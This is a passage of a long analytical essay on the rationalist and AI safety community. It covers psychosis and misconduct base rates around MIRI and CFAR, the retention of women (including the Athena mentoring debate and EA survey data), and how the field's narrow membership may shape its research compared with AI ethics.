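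An event organiser at Lightcone put more weight on selection, arguing that people who are ready to conclude that there is no God, or that the world may end soon, are probably less stable than average to begin with. The organiser recalled a guest who didn't notice failing to follow a simple physical instruction and who turned out to have a history of psychosis. Lopez accepted that selection mattered but replied that even vulnerable people don't break down at random, and that rationalist ideas often seemed to be involved in their breakdowns.

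One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Workplaces everywhere have bullies, and a murder with a philosophical justification gets far more coverage than one without, which is a good reason to distrust impressions formed from the news. Selective coverage matters less for Leverage and MIRI, because the main allegations against them came from former insiders writing online. Rationalists' unusual willingness to publish accounts of their breakdowns may also exaggerate the problem.

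### How many breakdowns would be normal?

Psychosis is the only harm that allows a rough calculation. Taylor knew of five people around MIRI and CFAR, herself included, whose breakdowns had led to psychiatric hospitalisation or jail. In the comments under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a reader passed on an argument from Kate Donovan that the number was surprisingly low. Donovan counted four cases in five years among at least 500 people. She put the lifetime risk of psychosis at 1 to 3 per cent, with most cases starting between ages 15 and 35.

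Suppose that all 500 people were in that age range and that the risk is spread evenly over those 20 years. If *N* is the number of people, *L* the lifetime risk and *t* the number of years, the expected number of new cases is

*N* × *L* × *t*/20.

With Donovan's figures, that is 500 × 0.01 × 5/20 = 1.25 cases at the lower risk and 3.75 at the higher one. Four cases is slightly more than even the higher figure. It looks low only when compared with the 5 to 15 cases expected over these people's whole lives. In her favour, Donovan suspected that the real community was larger, and her rates left out psychosis caused by drugs, even though at least one of the actual cases, Taylor's, involved psychedelics.

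The answer depends mostly on whom we count. Salamon puts the Bay Area's rationalists and their associates at several thousand. The people who regularly worked or socialised with MIRI and CFAR staff might have numbered 150, but that is a guess. The next table gives the expected number of new cases over five years for three populations. Its first column of results uses a pooled international estimate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 adults a year, which is lower than Donovan's rates partly because it includes older people.

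| Population | At 26.6 per 100,000 a year | At 1% lifetime risk | At 3% lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 500 people | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 3,000 people | 4.0 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

Four cases would be about four to twenty times the number expected in the smallest group, and no more than expected in the largest. But comparing Taylor's cases with the bottom row would be a mistake, because she counted people she had heard of, and nobody has searched for cases among the other few thousand. One pseudonymous commenter alleged several more cases near MIRI and CFAR, which others doubted.

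The timing of the cases is harder to explain by chance than their total. Taylor placed four of her five cases in 2017. Among 500 people at the 3 per cent risk, one would expect 0.75 cases a year, and the chance of four or more in a given year is about 0.7 per cent. The chance of at least one such year in five is only about 4 per cent. Four cases in a year would be unremarkable among 3,000 people, but Alexander and Vassar, who disagreed about much else, agreed that these people belonged to the same part of the rationalist social network. The cluster therefore suggests a common cause, which could be drugs, frightening ideas or a predisposition that friends shared.

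Commenters in the same discussion reported different experiences. A computer science academic had never heard of a case of psychosis among colleagues, though they knew of a couple of suicides and a murder, and thought it absurd to call four cases a low number. Another commenter had seen three psychotic episodes in three years of living in student households of 14 to 35 people. People hide psychosis, and rationalists may hear about more of it because they gossip across a large network.

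CFAR's workshops allow a narrower test. Of about 1,800 people who have attended its longer events, Salamon knows of two who became manic or psychotic at the event or shortly afterwards. If "shortly" means within two weeks of the start, they were at risk for about 69 person-years, and at Donovan's rates we would expect roughly 0.03 to 0.1 new cases. Two is many more than that, but her rates exclude mania, and both people seem to have had milder episodes before. Salamon also knows of one person who became ill after being accepted but before attending. Two cases against one is too little evidence to show that the workshops were dangerous, though it would justify asking applicants about their medical history.

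The same comparison for killings is even less certain. Americans commit roughly six murders per 100,000 people a year, so a random 3,000 Americans would commit about two in a decade. A population of mostly well-educated programmers should commit far fewer. Four of the six deaths linked to the Zizians are suspected murders, which would be a lot for a community of that size. But all four involve one small group, and a community that produces one murderous group in fifteen years may have been unlucky.

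### Why nobody has a rate for abuse

Even this sort of rough calculation does not work for sexual misconduct and psychological abuse. The 2023 magazine investigations relied on women who were willing to talk, not on a survey of everyone, and each included behaviour ranging from unwanted remarks to assault. Nobody knows how many women belonged to the community or how long they stayed.

The largest unknown is what share of incidents becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten women out of 500 have publicly described an assault that happened in the past ten years. If half of all assaults become public, there were 20 assaults, a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. If one in ten becomes public, there were 100, a rate of 2 per cent a year. The same ten reports could therefore come from a fairly safe community or a dangerous one. A better complaints system would also produce more reports,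 which would make the community look worse even though it was improving.

An anonymous survey could do much better if it used the same questions that universities put to their students. It would have to reach people who had left, since they may include those who were treated worst. Choosing a comparison group would still be hard, because people in a Berkeley group house may have no one in authority to turn to except a landlord. Undergraduates are close to rationalists in age but have deans and counsellors, and people at start-ups have employers and often a personnel department.

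### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky warned of this danger in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, which he published on Overcoming Bias in December 2007, before LessWrong existed. He argued that a good cause can become cultish without any hidden flaw, because people naturally close ranks and admire their own side too much. A group has to resist this constantly, he wrote, just as a house in a hot climate stays cool only while the air conditioner is running. He added that calling the cause "rationality" does not protect it.

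Later that month, in *Cultish Countercultishness*, he complained about newcomers who nervously asked whether they were joining a cult. Real cults, he wrote, recruit people in personal crises, deprive them of sleep, isolate them and hold daily meetings to confess impure thoughts. But he thought that cults differed from other groups in degree, and that asking members for reassurance was useless because members of a cult would also say no. He advised newcomers to examine the group's particular beliefs and behaviour, and not to be frightened off merely because it was odd.

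This was sensible advice, and Yudkowsky seems to have followed it himself, but it was less useful to recruits. When Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, she knew that some people worried it was a cult, and she reasoned that an unusual ideology didn't matter if it was reasonable. That is close to what the second essay recommends. But she could check whether MIRI was right about AI and still not know who would be "debugging" whom, or what would happen to someone who disagreed. The essays treat cultishness mainly as a failure of thinking. They offer much less advice on keeping work, housing and therapy apart, which is one of Brennan's main recommendations.

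Some people who quoted Yudkowsky also missed his warnings. Taylor wrote that someone told her she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky if she doubted that human-level AI was close. Yudkowsky was appalled, and said in the comments under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that he had written half of a small book against exactly that kind of argument and had done far more than society asks of anyone to prevent it. Another commenter replied that people make this mistake by default, and that they still have to work to avoid it after reading the Sequences.

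For some years Salamon tried to keep track of mental health crises in the wider community and to find people who could help, and she spent more than 200 hours trying to understand psychosis. She mostly stopped around 2018, partly because the community had grown too large for her to follow and partly because of conflicts with Vassar and some effective altruists. In her reply to Lopez, she compared rationalists with a church parish, where certain people treat the health of the congregation as their main duty. She guessed that almost no rationalists now saw that as their job, though she thought Lightcone's staff might. She wrote that the Sequences and HPMOR had told readers that the only meaningful work was happening in this community, and that many came but no one felt responsible for them.

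## Who stayed and who left

The available evidence cannot show whether women left AI safety at a higher rate than men. Nearly all of it comes from people who were still involved, and most of the figures are about effective altruism as a whole. Among effective altruists, men are slightly more satisfied with their community than everyone else is. Women who worked on AI safety, or spent time around it, have described several reasons somebody might leave.

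### How a group grows more alike

In the 1980s the psychologist Ben Schneider argued that organisations drift towards uniformity in three steps: attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members seem like them. Members then choose applicants who resemble them. Newcomers who turn out not to fit become uncomfortable, or their colleagues make them uncomfortable, and they leave. This can happen even if nobody wants a uniform group. Schneider thought the resulting similarity among members explained most of what is distinctive about an organisation. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes his view that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

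*Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) tested the model on 93 top management teams in American banking over four years. Teams whose members differed more in traits such as age, education and career history lost more people. Executives who differed from their teammates were also more likely to leave, although similarity did not help anyone get promoted. Teams that recruited from inside the firm later became more alike, which is a warning for any field that hires its acquaintances. But the study did not examine sex, and a bank executive has much more to lose by leaving than a 24-year-old on a six-month grant.

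Other tests give less support to the idea that misfits leave. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined data on managers, professionals and technical staff and found no link between similarity of personality and leaving. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, which measured personality at several points in time, found that selection contributed most to uniformity within organisations. The evidence that organisations attract different kinds of people is also weak. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations and found that those who chose one differed from those who chose the other only in their need for achievement. If AI safety works like these organisations, who it admits would explain more of its uniformity than who leaves.

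In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a corporate sales force of 300 people, 20 of them women, to learn what it is like to be in a small minority. She described three pressures on the women: they were conspicuous, so people noticed their mistakes; the men exaggerated the differences between the two groups; and colleagues saw the women as examples of a type rather than as individuals. Kanter thought rarity caused these pressures and that any group so outnumbered would face them. According to Psych Safety's *Men and Women of the Corporation*, a summary of her book, she expected the pressures to change as a "skewed" group became a "tilted" one, in which the minority makes up roughly 20 to 35 per cent.

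By Kanter's standard, the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 were a skewed group, and applicants to MATS in 2026 were a tilted one. If Kanter was right, newer entrants should have an easier time.

Kanter may have been only partly right. The sociologist Lynn Zimmer, in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, criticised the assumption that women's position will improve once there are enough of them. Status matters too, because a woman outnumbered by her juniors is in a different position from one outnumbered by her bosses. Contarello, Voci and colleagues (2006) tested Kanter's ideas on academics and found that women in the minority exaggerated the differences between the sexes more than men in the majority did. When they compared skewed settings with tilted ones, they found only one effect of the proportions themselves.

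When men outnumber women in a field, the average woman is approached more often, even if no man behaves differently. Suppose that each year one man in ten asks a female colleague on a date. In a field with equal numbers of men and women, the average woman is asked once in ten years. With nine men to each woman, she is asked 0.9 times a year, or nearly once every year. Each man may still think of his question as rare and harmless. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that men direct at women, including harassment.

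Yudkowsky described a third way for a group to grow more uniform, this time in its opinions. His 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* asks why cults sometimes become more fervent after a prophecy fails. He proposed that the doubters leave first, whereas the usual explanation is that members who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit it was wrong. He compared the doubters' departure to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain.

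A group's average confidence in its beliefs can rise a lot when sceptics leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If ten members have confidence levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the mean is 5.5. When the three least confident leave, the mean rises to 7, and the person at 4 becomes the most sceptical member. Those who remain then hear fewer objections, so they may also become more confident.

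Yudkowsky's examples included followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, many of whom left after a scandal over her affair with a younger associate. Another was a transhumanist mailing list that shifted to the left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most had gone. He concluded that a group should expel someone only well after expulsion seems justified. But he also saw some truth in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's claim that a science makes real progress only once its members stop explaining everything to outsiders. The LessWrong community wanted both tolerance for dissent and a private technical language, but the private language made it harder for many potential dissenters to join.

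### What unequal losses would look like

Even modest differences in how often people leave can reshape a field. Take one with 20 women and 80 men, which loses 20 per cent of its women and 10 per cent of its men each year and recruits nobody. After five years it has

20 × 0.8^5 ≈ 6.6 women and 80 × 0.9^5 ≈ 47.2 men.

Women have gone from 20 per cent of the field to 12 per cent.

AI safety has been recruiting very fast, though, and this hides such losses. Suppose that the field multiplies by *G* each year and that women are a share *e* of its recruits. Since 80 per cent of the women stay, recruitment has to supply *G* − 0.8 new women for each woman already there, and *G* − 0.9 new men for each man. Once the proportions settle down, the number of women per man is

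*e* / (1 − *e*) × (*G* − 0.9) / (*G* − 0.8).

If 27 per cent of recruits are women, women leave twice as fast as men, and the field stays the same size (*G* = 1), women end up at about 16 per cent of the field. If the field grows by 40 per cent a year, about as fast as AI safety grew between 2022 and 2025, they end up at about 24 per cent. The losses would then hardly be visible in the headcount until growth slowed.

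In winter 2023–24, MATS had 25 women per hundred men among its fellows and 8 per hundred among its mentors. The same arithmetic suggests that departures alone did not produce this gap. At the leaving rates in this example, the ratio would take nearly ten years to fall from 25 to 8. The field is so young that most people cannot have worked in it that long, so early recruits were probably more male than later ones, unless women were leaving even faster than in the example.

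### What women described

In 2012 a LessWrong user asked the site's women for anonymous submissions. Seven women sent about 18 pages, which the user published in instalments. The first instalment, *LW Women*, was about being a clever or geeky girl rather than about the forum. One contributor had visited a company at 16 about an internship. The all-male staff stared at her and remarked that she was a girl. Her prospective bossTalked about his previous female intern in a way that frightened her enough that she refused the placement. She struggled to explain why to the programme's director without sounding irrational.

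Another had taken up medieval combat as a student. The men were welcoming and had even read up on how to teach women, but the club's spare armour came from earlier fighters, nearly all of them men, and none of it fitted her. Her only scar from the sport came from armour that was far too big. The club later made sure to keep armour for both sexes. Kanter would probably have liked this story, because nobody was hostile and she was still hurt because so few women had fought there before her.

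Later instalments dealt with LessWrong itself. One woman found it cold and said people were far readier to point out her flaws than to express appreciation. She had grown a thick skin and thought the site put off women who hadn't. She added that asking the women who stayed reveals little about those who didn't. Another woman avoided saying anything that sounded feminist because she expected readers to downvote it. She disliked remarks about women's looks and wished people would say they meant averages when they made claims about the sexes.

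One of the seven liked the atmosphere and had trouble understanding why other women took offence. Some readers suspected she was a hoax, but a woman in the comments largely recognised her own experience in the account, and said the earlier posts had made her wonder whether she was a complete outlier. Accounts from seven volunteers can show that certain experiences happened, but not how common they were.

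The discussion also put off some people on the other side. One reader who wanted to conserve LessWrong's culture replied to the first instalment that they would mostly stay out of the comments, because they thought arguing would only strengthen an ideology they opposed. Yudkowsky's mechanism can remove people from either side of a dispute. If both feminists and anti-feminists leave a forum, the conversation may become calmer without anyone having learned anything.

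In 2023, a woman who had done AI safety research full-time for five years commented on *Announcing Athena*, Claire Short's post launching a mentoring programme for women. She wrote that she was often the only woman at lab meetings and research workshops, and very often the only one not married to a man who was also there. She said this did not bother her because of a quirk of her personality, but she thought it quite reasonable for others to avoid such a group.

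Her experience of looking for a mentor was more damaging. For a while, she wrote, it felt as though every senior researcher she approached had tried to date her instead and then avoided her when she said no, with "serious career consequences". Most of these men had been respectful, and the harm came from how often it happened. The multiplication described above was at work here too, in a field where a junior researcher needs a senior one to vouch for her. A complaints procedure would not have helped much, because few of the men had done anything a rule would forbid.

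She had stayed, and some of her account is positive. She found AI safety much less openly hostile to women than neighbouring communities she had known. She had also noticed many more women among researchers who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined at least five years earlier.

Sonia Joseph, who said in 2023 that she was one of the women in TIME's article on sexual misconduct, blamed the Bay Area's living arrangements. In a video that year, she compared its "hacker houses", where young technologists live and work together, to college fraternities with billions of dollars behind them and no HR department. Much professional networking happened in these houses, so a woman who stayed away for safety also missed introductions and jobs. Joseph later added that she should have said more about psychedelics, because a woman who has taken them often cannot consent to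 sex. Her description fits the wider technology scene as well as AI safety, and it explains how someone could fall behind professionally without deciding to leave.

*Silicon Valley's Rabbit Hole Problem* makes the strongest claim about departures. It says that many of its authors know more women with technical backgrounds who have left Silicon Valley than who are still there, and that everyone who left mentioned sexual experiences without consent. Abuse would be a major cause of attrition if that were typical, but the claim is about women they knew, in technology generally, and a woman who moved to Seattle for a better job had less reason to tell them her story.

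### The argument over Athena

Short wanted Athena to help women enter AI safety and stay in it. The programme was to begin in January 2024 with a week in Oxford, followed by two months of remote mentoring from established researchers. It was open to women and people of other marginalised genders with some research or technical experience. Short said they might face bias, family obligations, isolation, a lack of female role models, and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues.

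The announcement also cited research on the benefits of diversity and of women-only teaching, and most of the argument was about that research. A commenter called Larks checked four of the references. One was a magazine article, mostly about how female scientists had noticed women's needs in medicine and car safety. Another was a web page with an unsupported quotation from Oxfam. The other two were academic papers, one covering seven women on a software project and the other 74 in a science programme, and neither had a control group. Larks thought they had very little scientific merit, but said it would have been fair enough to argue simply that some women prefer such programmes.

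The researcher with five years' experience agreed about the studies but supported Athena anyway because of what she had seen. Other supporters preferred an argument that did not depend on diversity improving research. They said that if able people stay away or leave because of their sex, the field loses researchers it needs, so even someone who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe should object.

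Commenters disagreed about whether the premise was true. One cited a large review which found that hiring in male-dominated academic subjects favoured women, if anything. Another replied that the review had looked at six kinds of bias and found equal treatment in three, an advantage for women in one and an advantage for men in two. Neither point settles much about retention, since a woman can be hired fairly and later leave because of her colleagues.

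Short answered that the papers were only meant as extra support and that she regretted emphasising them. She had based the programme mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and EA, which she said had revealed specific patterns. She did not describe those patterns in her reply, so readers could not examine her better evidence.

An anonymous woman wrote that the thread would discourage her from starting a project in AI safety or EA. She accepted that people should point out weak evidence, but the long rebuttals and a challenge to Short to bet on her own success put her off. Her comment drew downvotes, and the account was later deactivated. One critic replied that good evidence matters on every subject, and that most people who agreed with him kept quiet because opposing programmes like this carried a social penalty. Both may have been describing their situations accurately. Larks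 was following a norm of checking every citation, which LessWrong and related communities do well, but here it plainly helped put off a potential contributor.

Short said the results would speak for themselves, and a reader asked her to state in advance what would count as success. One measure would be the number of participants who found research posts soon afterwards, which would show how well Athena helped women enter the field. Finding out whether it kept them there would take years and require a comparison with similar women who had not taken part.

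### What surveys of effective altruists found

The best figures on satisfaction come from the EA Survey, which covers many people with no interest in AI. In 2024, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10 on average and everyone else at 6.88. Individual scores varied much more than this gap between the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. Men also rated themselves slightly more likely to still be involved in three years, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

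In the survey, 14 per cent of respondents said their experience of EA had made their mental health worse, and 37 per cent said it had made it better. The average answer was almost the same for men as for other respondents. Among highly engaged respondents, 18 per cent reported harm, compared with 9 per cent of less engaged ones, but the highly engaged also reported benefits more often.

In the *EA Survey 2020*, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, more than half of respondents chose nothing from a list of factors that might have harmed their involvement. The most common choice, at 13 per cent, was personal contact with other effective altruists, which was also the most common answer to a question about what had most helped people do good. The survey found no significant difference between men and others in what had harmed their involvement, but few people had chosen any factor,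 so it could easily have missed a small one. Respondents who were not men credited personal contacts and local groups more often than men did. If women rely more on other people for their place in a community, that community has more to lose when those people behave badly.

A year earlier, women had been more likely than men to say that EA's elitism, lack of diversity or unfriendliness kept them from getting more involved. But women most often named a shortage of suitable jobs, which was also the second most common barrier among men.

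These surveys suggest a small difference in how men and women experience EA, and they probably understate it. Someone who left in disgust in 2019 was unlikely to fill in a questionnaire in 2020, and if more women than men had left that way, the women who remained would look more contented than women in general had been. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had the same problem. Respondents could say that an organisation or book had hindered them "a lot", yet every item on the list came out as helpful overall. Their answers were also not anonymous to the foundation.

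If Yudkowsky is right that doubters leave first, the veterans who remain should be the most enthusiastic. But in the 2024 survey, people who had joined before 2010 rated their satisfaction at 6.25 on average, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. Enthusiasm probably fades with time, which could hide the effect of doubters leaving, and someone can be fed up with a community yet fully convinced of its beliefs. Still, the figures do not look like those of a movement reduced to its fanatics.

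### Leaving a job, a community or a subject

For *Retention in EA* (2021), Ben West asked roughly 20 people, mostly local group organisers, why others had left effective altruism. They mainly said that people could not find a way to contribute, did not fit in or fell out with someone, had a child or moved house, or burned out. Several said that people rarely left for a single reason. One thought that when a heavily involved person left, conflict was almost always part of the reason.

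In the 2019 EA Survey, about 420 respondents described someone they knew who had disengaged from effective altruism. Around 31 per cent thought the person had lost interest in the ideas, and 30 per cent mentioned bad experiences with other effective altruists. Respondents cited bad experiences especially often when the person had been among the most committed. Each answer is a second-hand guess about one acquaintance, and the respondent may never have heard the real reason, particularly if it was an assault or a breakdown.

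Distrust of leaders became a more common complaint after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that about a year later, among people still involved enough to answer the survey, 46 per cent wanted the collapse to lead to more change than it had, and 41 per cent thought EA had a leadership vacuum.

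People can leave a community without leaving AI safety. Jessica Taylor left her job at MIRI in 2017 but was still posting on LessWrong four years later. Émile Torres broke with the movement altogether after ten years and became one of its fiercest critics, while continuing to write about AI. Others had never belonged, probably including most academics who wrote articles on AI safety. In the 2019 survey, about a dozen people volunteered that they had no interest in the EA "community" and only wanted to act on EA's ideas.

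A woman who stops going to parties in Berkeley and takes a university post has left the community but is still doing the research, and she may even do it better there. But if people hear about grants at those parties, as they often did in the 2010s, staying away could slowly end her career in the field. Surveys that measure only whether someone is still "involved" would not distinguish between leaving the community and leaving the field.

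### What following recruits would take

None of these surveys tracks a group of AI safety recruits from the day they arrive. Rethink Priorities tried something similar for effective altruism in 2018, using people's repeated answers to the EA Survey to estimate that roughly 60 per cent stayed for several years. But Peter Hurford, who wrote up the analysis, warned that active members may not fill in the survey, and that there were no comparable figures from other movements to show whether that rate was good or bad. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people in EA*, a team working on the subject admitted that it might find things were really bad or mostly all right.

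A proper study would start with everyone who entered AI safety in a given year through a fellowship, a grant or a first job, and record how each person came to the field. An interviewer who does not award grants would then contact them every year, including those who had left, and ask separately whether they still worked on AI safety, whether they still belonged to a rationalist or EA community, and why anything had changed. The study would also need a comparison group, such as people who started in machine learning at the same time, because many young researchers of both sexes change direction in their twenties.

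It would also take years. MATS made 126 offers for its summer 2026 programme. If 31 had gone to women and 95 to men, and these people left at the rates in the earlier example, about six women and nine or ten men would have left after a year. That difference could easily be due to chance. After five years, about 21 of the 31 women and 39 of the 95 men would have left, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Combining several cohorts would give an answer sooner, if somebody had kept the addresses of the people who left.

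## Which perspectives were missing, and did the research suffer?

Some viewpoints were scarce in AI safety, and the field's topics and methods seem to reflect the people who worked in it. It is far less certain that other people would have done better research. Outsiders have caught some specific mistakes, but the best-known mathematical argument for diverse groups does not settle the question. The early group, though narrow, also noticed a danger that most AI researchers were ignoring.

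Evidence that a viewpoint was rare in a field doesn't show that its absence changed the research, or that any change was for the worse. A field that lacks conservatives, lawyers or women can still run the experiments it would have run with them, or run different ones that are no worse.

### Opinions among alignment researchers

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, most of whom it found through LessWrong and the EA Forum. The women were slightly less likely than the men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think the work requires a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

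The sample had almost nine men for each woman, so these comparisons rest on 12 or 13 women. If one of 12 women moved her answer from one end of a five-point scale to the other, the women's average would shift by a third of a point. For groups of these sizes, chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when a difference reaches about 0.6 standard deviations, which is not a small difference. AE Studio reported no significance test for these differences. It also asked many questions, so a few gaps would probably have appeared even if men and women thought alike.

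Applications to MATS provide a larger sample. Of the 719 applicants who stated a gender, probably between 170 and 200 were women. Women leaned towards governance and men towards interpretability. Women were also more likely than men to express interest in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. That fits AE Studio's finding about coexistence. But the published comparison does not account for what applicants had studied, which MATS thought might explain such differences.

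More than 55 per cent of all AE Studio's respondents, not only the women, agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, though they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about it. In free-text answers, several asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. A researcher who would like to hire a psychologist but believes colleagues would think it a waste of money may never suggest it, so the field could stay narrow even if most of its members want it broader.

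Only four alignment researchers, about 3 per cent, called themselves conservative, while about 55 per cent were progressive to some extent. Of the roughly 250 effective altruists in the companion survey, about 80 per cent were progressive and two were conservative. AE Studio compared this with the well-known shortage of conservatives in universities, so recruiting through rationalist communities may not be the cause. The shortage probably matters little for neural network experiments but more for proposed laws, which may need conservative votes.

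AE Studio also reported that respondents described a community that was "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders". It was interpreting a language model's summary of optional answers, so the description doesn't show how many people held that opinion. The scaled questions provide better evidence that respondents generally did not think current research covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. Even if they were right, narrow recruitment may not be the reason, since people working on a very hard problem would be discouraged too.

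Evidence from co-authorship is mixed on whether AI safety research is insular. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, mapped collaboration across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Chains of co-authors linked more than 95 per cent of them in a single network. Universities were more central to it than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which published the most papers but collaborated less with others. AI safety institutions therefore do work together. But the students chose the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong's "best of" list, to represent what practitioners see as the canon. A co-authorship map also can't show who was never invited to collaborate.

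### What AI safety and AI ethics study

AI ethics researchers studied different problems from AI safety researchers, which is the clearest sign that other people might have done different research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Only the ethics papers used words to do with racial disparity, injustice or facial recognition. Ethics researchers also wrote far more about working conditions, the environment, and people who cannot appeal against an automated decision. Only the safety papers used words to do with catastrophic risk, and safety researchers were almost alone in studying AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, or how outsiders might tamper with the signal that rewards an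 AI system for good behaviour.

The two fields also used different methods. Ethics researchers often brought the people a system would affect into its design, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers studied the internals of models to find out how they compute their answers, and only they tried to imagine the world after AGI. Even when researchers in both fields studied the same subject, they tended to ask different questions about it.

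| Shared subject | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI systems | Whether people can use the explanation of a decision about them | How to understand, monitor and control a model's inner workings |
| Governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems are reliable, and how people might misuse them |
| Testing | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether systems perform badly or have dangerous abilities |
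| Training data | Where the data came from and who owns it | How the data affect a model's abilities and what it memorises |

This contrast is partly circular, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to decide in advance which papers counted as safety, and a paper about warehouse workers was unlikely to qualify. Safety researchers aren't neglecting a problem if another field already covers it. Critics need to show that neither field studied some problems, or that one field took money and attention that the other needed. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* suspected the second, saying of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence".

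AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model judge how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95 per cent did so barely or not at all. Some 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to AI ethics, and 75 per cent of ethics papers never referred to AI safety. Ethics papers were also more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing outright, though fewer than 2 per cent of them did. These classifications are rough. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model, then more closely after they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. They also don't compare the gap with those between other neighbouring fields, which may be just as wide, for example between computer vision and robotics.

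Co-authorship shows a similar split. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field. It also calls the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But that figure was still 86.4 per cent after a random shuffle of the "safety" and "ethics" labels, since a network with a few very prolific authors will depend on them however one divides it. And of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 51 per cent had work that matched keywords from both fields.

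The rationalist route can explain only part of this divide. Many of the safety papers study two ordinary machine learning problems: hostile inputs that fool a model, and models that fail on unfamiliar data. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 people, mostly recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI. It found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and valued studies with human participants less than researchers who study AI in its social setting did. Dislike of messy human data is common enough in computer science that a field staffed by programmers would probably have had it without LessWrong.

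That survey also suggests that recruiting from AI ethics would bring in few non-Western concerns. More than 90 per cent of its participants were in North America or Europe, even though it covered governance, philosophy and social research as well as technical work.

One interview shows how a shortage of women can alter research directly. A doctoral student in a highly theoretical group was interested in combining AI theory with the study of people. She held back from studies with human participants because colleagues might conclude that she was there only as a woman, doing "'woman' research". This is one person's account, and her group may have been unusual, but the field lost studies she might have done even though she had already joined it.

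### A separate vocabulary

AI safety developed terms that most other AI researchers did not use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 21 per cent were fairly or very familiar with "instrumental convergence", the term for the shared subgoals that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this.) Seventy-seven per cent had little or no familiarity with "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

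Every discipline has obscure specialist terms, however. Field also asked about standard ideas from machine learning, and 41 per cent of respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. AI safety vocabulary was less familiar, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the 63 per cent figure alone.

About half of the experts agreed with the idea behind the unfamiliar term, that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So the survey is good evidence that the two groups use different terms, but weaker evidence that they hold different beliefs. Using different terms can still do harm, because a newcomer who searches the literature for "self-preservation" may miss work that uses only the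 other term.

Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation for "instrumental convergence" was −0.23, so familiarity with that term accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

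### The argument that diverse groups solve problems better

People who claim that a more diverse field would do better research often cite *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004). The paper describes a computer simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high one. Each problem solver, or agent, is a list of three step lengths. An agent at point 100 with steps of 1, 4 and 11 first checks point 101 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 4 points ahead of its current position, then 11, and repeats the cycle until none of its steps leads to a higher value.

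In a group, each agent starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when no agent can improve on the current point. Hong and Page ranked all possible agents by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the best with a group drawn at random, averaging the results over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
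| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best agents tended to use the same steps. They got stuck in the same places, so a second agent could add little to the first. The comparison appeals to critics of AI safety's recruitment because a field that selects everyone by one test, such as success in mathematics contests, may hire several people who think the same way.

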